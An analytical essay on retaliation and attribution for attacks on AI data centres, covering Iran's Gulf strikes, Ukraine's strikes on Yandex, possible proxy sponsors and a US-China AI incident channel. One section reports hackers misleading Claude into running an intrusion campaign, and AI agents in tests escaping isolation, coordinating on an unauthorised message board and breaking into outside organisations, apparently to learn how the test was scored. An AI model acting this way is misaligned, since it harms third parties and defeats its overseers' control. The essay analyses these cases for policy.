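Iran said it struck Gulf data centres because American AI was used in the war. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly accepts this reason. The magazine belongs to the Quincy Institute, which argues for a less military American foreign policy. According to the article, American forces used Claude, an Anthropic AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence assessments and to identify targets. It adds that Gulf governments had let American companies build the region's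 AI infrastructure. Iran's Mehr news agency likewise argues that a data centre serving both an economy and an army loses its protection as a civilian site. But no public evidence shows that the buildings Iran hit were doing military work, and the strikes did cut off banks and their customers.

The damage has lasted. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon said on 15 September it was "unable to restore access" to data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, found more than 130 computing services still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored in each. Most customers had used backups to resume work in other regions, according to Mint's *Decoded*. An AI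 developer in the same position would lose its machines and much time but keep any trained model it had stored elsewhere.

AI data centres are larger and much more expensive than the sites Iran hit. The full five-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would cost at least $250 billion, based on the Wall Street Journal's estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and placing drone defences nearby, and EnterpriseAM says they may spread the campus across the country. Doug Madory, an internet analyst, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, saying that "if you hit two, you scare the others off". So far this is only partly true. OpenAI, which had agreed to be the campus's first tenant, hadn't signed a lease six months after the strikes. But work on more than $100 billion of Gulf projects has continued, and Amazon and Microsoft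 still plan to open data centres in Saudi Arabia this year.

Because Iran attacked openly, nobody had to trace the drones, and Iran could state its reasons and demands. In October 2026 the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. A front group could burn down a data centre, but it couldn't announce such a policy on Iran's behalf without revealing Iran's involvement.

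The strikes also hurt the host country more than the owner's government. By the Wall Street Journal's count, Iran fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, far more than at Israel. Retaliation over an AI project could hit a third country too, because companies build data centres wherever they find power and land.

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's main search and cloud company, reportedly in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. The sites housed three supercomputers with American-designed Nvidia chips, which export restrictions make hard for Russia to replace. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. Mint considers the long-term effect on Russian AI uncertain.

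The debate over MAIM focuses on the United States and China, but Iran and Ukraine, neither of them a serious contender to build superintelligence, carried out these strikes for their own reasons.

### Four possible sponsors

The table compares four governments that might use proxies to retaliate for sabotage of their AI projects. The last two columns are judgements based on how earlier proxy attacks turned out.

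| Sponsor | Channels that exist | Known use against AI projects or data centres | Likely speed of tracing | Would the target understand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Contracted hackers; satellite companies that sell to Iran | Espionage against technology companies; no known destruction | Months to years | Poorly |
| United States | Armed partners; its own agencies for cyberattacks | None known through a proxy | Slow for investigators, faster through leaks | Well |
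| Russia | Recruits hired online; tolerated ransomware gangs | No publicly established case | Quick suspicion, few arrests | Poorly, amid its other sabotage |
| Gulf host such as the UAE | Hired hacking companies; armed groups abroad | None known | Possibly years | Poorly: Iran would suspect others |

China could retaliate through companies such as i-Soon, or through footholds like those Volt Typhoon gained in American infrastructure. Tracing such intrusions has been slow. About four years after the Microsoft Exchange break-ins, Italy arrested a man accused of taking part. But American companies suffer Chinese intrusions constantly, and one more would look like espionage unless something stopped working. Even then, the victim would recognize it as retaliation only by connecting the damage to a sabotaged Chinese laboratory that Beijing might never have publicly mentioned.

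Beijing might have an easier option in Iran. Chinese satellite companies have allegedly sold images that helped Iran and the Houthis aim their attacks, and Iran has its own reasons to hit American computing facilities in the Gulf. To retaliate, China might only have to let a company sell more or better images. This is speculation, and nothing public suggests that China has considered it. It would also be a poor way to send a warning, because Washington already believes Iran is getting such images and would have no reason to see more of them as retaliation.

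The United States has armed proxies in other people's wars, as it did in Afghanistan, but it has none fighting China. Against Russia it has Ukraine, a partner that already bombs data centres, although no public evidence shows that Washington asked it to hit Yandex. For a cyberattack, the United States would probably use its own agencies. Judging by Stuxnet, officials would disclose the operation to American newspapers within a few years. China would hardly need those reports to blame the United States, because it already accuses the National Security Agency of attacking its national time service.

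American AI companies could themselves become proxies. They own most of the projects a rival might sabotage, so they would have a motive to retaliate, and they have skilled staff. American law forbids a private company to break into an attacker's computers in reprisal. If one did so anyway and the government ignored it, the United States would be tolerating a proxy, much as it accuses Russia of doing.

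Russia has the proxy channel best suited to arranging arson quickly. It can hire strangers online, and police have made arrests in only a quarter of its operations in Europe. The Yandex strikes give it a motive, whether it blames only Ukraine or also the governments that arm Ukraine. But when a warehouse burns, European governments already suspect Russia and attribute the fire to the war. They would see a fire at a German data centre the same way, so Moscow would have to hint that it was retaliating for Yandex, which would weaken its denial.

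The UAE, a Gulf state that hosts AI facilities, has the money to retaliate through proxies and some relevant experience. In 2021 three Americans who had worked for US intelligence or the military admitted in a deal with prosecutors that they had hacked for an Emirati company. In 2024 a United Nations panel concluded that reports of the UAE arming one side in Sudan's civil war were credible, though the UAE denies doing so. Fighters in Sudan can't do much to Iran, however, and no proxy reprisal for the Amazon strikes is publicly known. The UAE has strong reasons not to attempt one, because it needs Washington's permission to buy advanced chips and lies within 200 miles of Iran. Iran usually blames Israel and the United States for covert attacks, so if the UAE did hire hackers, Iran might well punish one of those two instead, and the hacking would not deter it from attacking Emirati data centres.

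### When the intermediary is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little human help. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude as an agent to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers told Claude it was testing defences for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Claude also reported finding passwords that didn't work. Beijing regularly denies hacking of this kind.

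In that campaign people chose the targets, and the agent, Claude, was closer to a tool than a proxy. Like a hired recruit, it had been misled about who it was working for and couldn't have revealed much about its employer. But a recruit deletes his messages, while Claude's instructions were on Anthropic's servers, which is how the company discovered the campaign.

In 2026 AI agents attacked outsiders without orders. Between 11 and 13 July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, a research group that tests AI models and investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how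 the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth case.

A government could exploit this record, though this is inference, since no state is known to have tried. Before 2026, a state caught with an AI agent inside a rival's network would have sounded ridiculous blaming the agent. Now it could point to two leading American companies whose agents had done the same.

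The earlier worked example, in which the victim strikes only if it is more than 75 per cent sure, shows how much this excuse could help a sponsor. Suppose investigators are 90 per cent sure that a rival's laboratory ran the agents. If one such break-in in ten is an accident, the victim is 81 per cent sure that the rival meant it, and it strikes. If one in four is an accident, the victim is only about 68 per cent sure, and it holds back. The sponsor benefits from other people's accidents even though it hasn't hidden where the agents came from.

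A sponsor could also arrange the accident by giving an agent a broad goal and weak restrictions, running it near a rival's network, and waiting. This deliberate agency slack may be the hardest kind to prove, because no order to attack would exist.

The excuse has weaknesses, though. OpenAI's agents wanted information about their test, and their choice of target made little sense as policy. An agent's attack on a rival's training cluster two weeks after sabotage at home would look much less accidental. An agent also usually leaves a record of its instructions and steps. OpenAI let outside investigators study its agents' behaviour, so a government that made the same claim but refused to show any records would lead others to suspect that it had ordered the attack.

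The legal benefit would depend on who ran the agent. If it belonged to a private company, the victim would face the usual difficulty of tying a proxy to a state. If a military or intelligence service ran it, the excuse that it disobeyed would probably fail, because a state is responsible for its officers' acts even when they disobey. No court has yet applied that rule to a machine.

The excuse could also be dangerous for a state in the situation MAIM describes. Its rivals would be watching for signs of an AI powerful enough to threaten them, and announcing that its system had escaped control and broken into foreign networks would give them another reason to sabotage the project. A government might find it safer to be suspected of ordering the attack.

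### Whether AI helps or hinders tracing

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a future in which confident attribution becomes impossible. Nobody who attacked the United States with nuclear weapons could expect to get away with it, because satellites detect missile launches and laboratories can analyse the material from a bomb. But AI might help attackers create weapons that are much harder to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks or biological weapons that take a long time to show their effects. It could also produce disinformation that points investigators at the wrong culprit.

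Kempkey and colleagues expect autonomous weapons and faster decisions to erode the deniability that has let sponsors keep their distance from proxy wars, and they think AI could make conflicts easier to monitor from public sources. They also think AI might let a sponsor build a proxy network without the decades of training and funding that Iran put into its own, but they are less confident in this than in their other claims about terrorism because nobody has done it yet.

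These views conflict less than they seem to, since they mostly concern different kinds of attack. Investigators often trace hackers through habits, such as the Farsi that French agencies found on the servers used against the refrigerators. An AI agent could work without leaving traces of its operator's language or office hours in the code. In an arson attack, a handler in Tehran could use AI to write convincing messages in Swedish or Dutch, but he would still have to pay someone to set the fire, and the police could search that person's phone.

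In a cyberattack, a hacker who uses a commercial AI model gives its maker a record of everything he asks. A state that runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers leaves no such record with an outside company, and Generous and colleagues point out that open models are not far behind commercial ones. The campaign that Anthropic caught may therefore be a poor guide to the ones that matter most. A capable intelligence service that wanted revenge for a sabotaged laboratory would presumably know from Anthropic's report that using a commercial model risks detection.

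Relying on companies also creates a trust problem. In 2025 some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its findings. A Chinese official would have even more reason to doubt an American company that sells AI to the US military.

Better tracing might not make the world safer. Washington could ignore the Soviet pilots over Korea only while the public didn't know about them, and AI tools might let any newspaper identify the sponsor of an attack within a day. That could put leaders under pressure to respond, especially if the attack hit a project they believed would decide their country's future.

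### The US–China incident channel

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement a day later. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

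A channel of this kind suits accidents like those of 2026. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Washington could tell Beijing before Beijing decided it was under attack. How soon it could do so would depend on how quickly the company reported the incident to the government. OpenAI took until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, and the public learned of Anthropic's cases more than three months after the earliest of them.

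It would also give a sponsor an official way to deliver a false story. This could still be useful, because a government that wanted to avoid a fight could accept a doubtful explanation more easily in private than in public. It could also ask for records and draw its own conclusions if the other side refused. Generous and colleagues recommend going further, with agreed norms on when AI infrastructure is a lawful target and measures to build confidence about how each side uses AI in its armed forces. They don't expect such measures to be reliable, but they think the measures would make misunderstandings less likely.

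Earlier channels have failed when they were most needed. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart, according to the Pentagon. The calls between Biden and Putin about ransomware did not continue after Russia invaded Ukraine. The new channel also leaves out Iran, Russia and the Gulf states, so it would not have helped when the drones hit Amazon's data centres.
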